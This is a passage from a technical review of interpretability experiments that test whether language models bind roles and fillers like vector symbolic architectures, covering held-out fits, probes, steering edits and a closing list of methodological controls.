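This flexibility matters in practice. McCoy and colleagues ran their held-out test on the full-stop vectors of three language models, using examples with five pairs withheld from the fit. Without any restriction on the fit, accuracy was 0%, no better than placing the five words at random. Accuracy rose to between 86% and 90% when they added a penalty that pushes whole entries of the filler and role vectors to zero, leaving the fit fewer dimensions. They chose the penalty's strength using some of the withheld pairs and ran the final tests on others.

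The hidden states were the same in both cases, so they must have contained the regularity both times. The unrestricted fit could succeed without capturing it. Results on familiar pairs alone could not have shown whether the fit had captured a shared structure or memorised a vector for each pair.

A flexible fit does not always memorise. Zhang and McCoy used no such penalty in their sentence fits, yet the explained variance fell only slightly for sentences with a noun in an unseen role. A fit that had memorised each noun-role pair could not have predicted that noun's contribution. The two tests also differ in difficulty. Zhang and McCoy measured explained variance on sentences with at most two unseen pairs, whereas McCoy and colleagues required every word to be right.

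In GPT-OSS, the penalty made no difference on the three language tasks, where accuracy on unseen pairs was already 100% without it. The role vectors for those tasks had only 50 entries each, while there were many more than 50 roles, which may have restricted the fit enough to make the penalty unnecessary. In arithmetic, the penalty raised accuracy from 8% to only 43%.

Withholding pairs rules out atomic features, but it does not rule out addition. If each vector is a letter vector plus a position vector, a fit can learn the letter from other positions and the position from other letters, then add them correctly for a pair it has never seen. Where each vector holds a single pair, an experimenter could separate addition from multiplication using four vectors:

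h(Q, first) − h(Q, third) − h(M, first) + h(M, third)

Under addition, each letter and each position appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the result is zero. With one matrix per role, the result is (M_first − M_third)(f_Q − f_M), which is generally not zero. Layer normalisation could also produce a small remainder, so the experimenter would have to compare the length of the result with that of an ordinary difference such as h(Q, first) − h(M, first).

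| Code | Several pairs added into one vector | A pair left out of the fit | The four-vector difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, Af + Br | Pairing lost | Predictable | Zero |
| Atomic features | Pairing kept | Unpredictable | Usually not zero |
| One matrix per role | Pairing kept | Predictable | Usually not zero |

Feng and Steinhardt's ID swap is indirect evidence for addition in the capitals task. They used the same difference vector for every name, and the swap would have worked badly if a tag's effect depended strongly on the name.

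Edits calculated from a fitted formula have the same limits as the fit. McCoy and colleagues' adjective edits would work just as well with atomic features, because the edit vectors came from fits that included every role-filler pair. Inserting a pair left out of the fit would be much better evidence, because the researcher would have to construct its vector from the role and the filler.

### Reading a role and using it

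A decoder can add structure that the model lacks. For example, the decoder network in Bronzini and colleagues' Hyperdimensional Probe learned to output denmark ∘ krone + mexico ∘ peso, so it may have computed the products itself instead of reading them from the model.

A simple control would be to train the same network on a different code for the same pairs. The target could use circular convolution or reserve a separate block of entries for each of the four words. If the network recovered *peso* equally well from these codes, its success with the elementwise product would show that the state contains the words and their pairing, but not what operation joins them.

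Dawlah and colleagues tested whether the model uses the information that a probe can read. Their sentences paired a doctor with a nurse, a teacher with a student, or a driver with a passenger, in four kinds of construction. Most of their tests concern the workspace, in which each vocabulary word has a direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to output that word. For each vector, they selected the 16 directions that together reproduced it best.

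The table shows the range of accuracy across the three models, with chance at 50%. Dawlah and colleagues describe a test that leaves out one pair of people at a time, but their near-perfect accuracies are for pairs the probe had seen in training.

| What the probe receives | Familiar pairs, at the last token | A new pair, at the person's own token |
|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | 97.5–98.9% | 59.4–64.4% |
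| Stream without the workspace part | 94.9–98.4% | 60.3–62.6% |
| Random subspace with 16 dimensions | 58.9–64.3% | 57.5–71.3% |
| Workspace part | 57.3–58.7% | 51.0–52.4% |

Role information clearly lies mostly outside the workspace part. But much of that part's low score must come from its small size, because a random 16-dimensional subspace scored only 2 to 6 percentage points higher on familiar pairs. The comparison is also slightly uneven, since the researchers selected new workspace directions for every vector but kept the random subspace fixed.

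The results for new pairs are more relevant to the VSA reading. If the model marked agents by adding the same vector to each of them, a probe trained on doctors and teachers should also work on drivers, but it did only a little better than chance. This would be expected if the marking depends on the person, as it would with atomic features or a product. But with only three pairs of people, the probe may have learned details of the two pairs it was trained on. The figures are also noisy, and in Qwen the random subspace even did better than the whole stream.

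Next, Dawlah and colleagues tried to steer the models. After a sentence such as *The lawyer treated the doctor*, they asked the models who treated someone, and measured the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of *doctor* to that of *lawyer*. In their worked example, this log ratio averaged 8.6 when the doctor gave the treatment and −1.7 when the lawyer did, a gap of about 10.

The steering direction is the average, over many sentences, of the small changes to the residual stream that most favour one person's name over the other's as the answer. Pushing Gemma 3 12B along this direction raised the preference for that name by 0.94, and pushing the opposite way lowered it by 0.99. A random direction hardly changed it. The effect was similar in Gemma 3 27B but absent in Qwen.

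A direction derived from the answer should change the answer, so that change doesn't show that the direction represents a role. Dawlah and colleagues therefore also measured whether pushing along it reduced the gap between sentences in which the person is the agent and those in which someone else is, and it didn't in any of the three models. In Gemma 3 27B, the gap grew slightly as the push became stronger, but it grew about as much when they pushed along the direction for a person who wasn't in the sentence. They conclude that the workspace contains directions that steer a model's answers about roles but not the representation it uses to assign those roles.

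There are two reasons to be careful with this conclusion. The first, which Dawlah and colleagues acknowledge, is that their editing method may have been too weak. When they tried to replace one person with another, the probability of the new name rose by less than half a percentage point in every model. The second, which they don't discuss, is that their measure can miss a change of role. Suppose a push towards "agent" adds 1 to the preference in every sentence, whether or not the person was already the agent. The gap then stays the same, even if the push works by changing the role. The measure detects such a change only if the push has less effect on people who are already agents.

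The last experiment removed the workspace part, this time limited to ten directions, from the vector at the person's token. In Gemma 3 27B, accuracy on the role question fell from 99% to 74%, while accuracy on a control question about which person matched a professional cue stayed at 92%. Removing a random subspace did almost no damage to the role answers in particular. So at least one model seems to need the workspace part for this task, although a probe could read very little about roles from it. Qwen showed no comparable damage. In Gemma 3 12B, accuracy on the control question fell too, so the test couldn't isolate binding.

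A model may need a part of its state even when a probe fails on it. A researcher who unbinds a filler from a hidden state still has to show that the model's answer depends on that filler.

### The same signature from different mechanisms

An edit that works reliably may not identify the mechanism behind it. Li and Webb trained networks from scratch to complete abstract patterns. If the example is *fig pen pen*, which follows the rule ABB, and the next two words are *cup hat*, the answer is *hat*. After *fig pen fig*, which follows ABA, the answer would be *cup*. The actual items were arbitrary tokens that changed from prompt to prompt.

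To change the rule inside a network, the researchers averaged the vectors at the third token separately over many ABA prompts and many ABB prompts. They then subtracted one average from a new prompt's vector and added the other, at every layer. They measured the flip rate, which is how often the network then gave the answer for the opposite rule.

| Network | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Transformer the size of GPT-2 small | 100% |
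| Separate MLP weights for every position | 100% |
| One shared matrix for queries, keys and values | 100% |
| Small network in place of the query–key dot product | About 90% |
| Plain MLP without attention | 100% |

Dhayalkar's soft unbinding account treats keys as roles and values as fillers, and it relies on dot products to match a cue with a role. In the altered transformers with one shared matrix, a token's key and value are the same vector, and one of the networks had no dot products. Neither change removed the signature, so a high flip rate on this task is not evidence for soft unbinding.

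The plain MLP differs even more. It receives all the token embeddings joined into one long vector and has no attention heads or separate vector for each token, so the researchers had to add the edit to its entire hidden vector. Each network's state has a component that selects the rule and doesn't depend on the particular tokens. This regularity is interesting, but the edit doesn't show how a network stores the two candidate answers or retrieves the right one. Li and Webb say that how an MLP does this is still an open question.

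The training data affected the flip rate much more than the architecture did. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the flip rate was 5% for transformers trained on two rules and 95% for those trained on ten. With two rules, it was close to 100% once the vocabulary reached 500 tokens. In another test, the flip rate was 98% when no tokens were restricted to a single role during training and near 0% when all of them were.

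The networks trained on restricted tokens answered ordinary test prompts almost perfectly, so these low flip rates are not just the result of failing to learn the task. But when Li and Webb reversed the roles of the tokens, networks with a small vocabulary failed, because they had learned which tokens belong in which role rather than the rule. Correct answers can therefore come from different mechanisms too, and the mechanism can change during training. Networks with small vocabularies first reached high accuracy with a low flip rate, which rose sharply only after much more training.

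Li and Webb also studied how the rule produces the answer in the standard transformer. They trained a probe on ABA prompts to identify which of the two final words had role A, then tested it on ABB prompts. In the first five layers, the probe's output matched the role perfectly. From the eighth layer onwards, it matched the correct answer instead, whatever that answer's role. This result and the vectors' paths through the layers suggested that the network rotates its state under only one of the two rules, so that the correct word ends up in the part of the state that determines the output.

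Such a rotation would be one of the closest matches to a VSA operation in a trained model, since multiplying by an orthogonal matrix can bind or unbind. But the researchers inferred it from probes and plots of the main directions of variation, without estimating a rotation matrix on some tokens and testing whether it predicted the vectors for others. A network that wrote the answer in a new place and erased the old copy could produce similar results. The mechanism is also specific to these networks. Earlier work found that pretrained language models apply such rules with attention heads that operate on abstract symbols and then retrieve the matching tokens.

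Li and Webb repeated the comparison on a binding task, in which a network reads *Alice friendly Bob tall Bob* and has to answer *tall*. At the final name, they subtracted the average vector for questions about the first pair and added the average for questions about the second, or the reverse. This flipped the answer 100% of the time in both the transformer and the MLP, including for names they had left out of the averages.

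This test is weaker than Feng and Steinhardt's ID swap because it changes which pair the question is about, not how the names and attributes are paired. A network could pass it without any tags on the pairs. For instance, the MLP receives each word in a fixed part of its input, so it could compare the final name with the first name and, if they match, output the word in the second position. The researchers had further evidence of a lookup in the transformer, where two heads in the first layer carried information about which pair to use and heads in later layers fetched the attribute. The MLP has no such heads, so the same edit must work through a different implementation there.

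### Controls for a claim of VSA structure

A claim that a trained model binds or unbinds vectors as a VSA does should pass the following controls:

1. Compare the number of entries in the filler and role vectors with the number of fillers and roles, and fit a list of atomic features as a baseline. In Zhang and McCoy's patching experiment, the formula had more free parameters than such a list.
2. Leave some pairs out of the fit, then both predict their vectors and insert them by editing. The fits to full-stop vectors scored 0% on unseen pairs until McCoy and colleagues restricted their dimensions.
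3. Where each vector holds one pair, test whether addition fits as well as a product. The letter transformers and the binding IDs both need this check.
4. Train any added decoder on a different code as well. The Hyperdimensional Probe may owe its products to its training target.
5. Test an edit on a change that should work, and choose a measure that could detect a change of role. The steering results of Dawlah and colleagues are hard to interpret without both.
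6. Run the same edit on a network that lacks the proposed mechanism. If it works there too, as it did in Li and Webb's MLPs, the claim needs evidence from the component that is supposed to do the binding.
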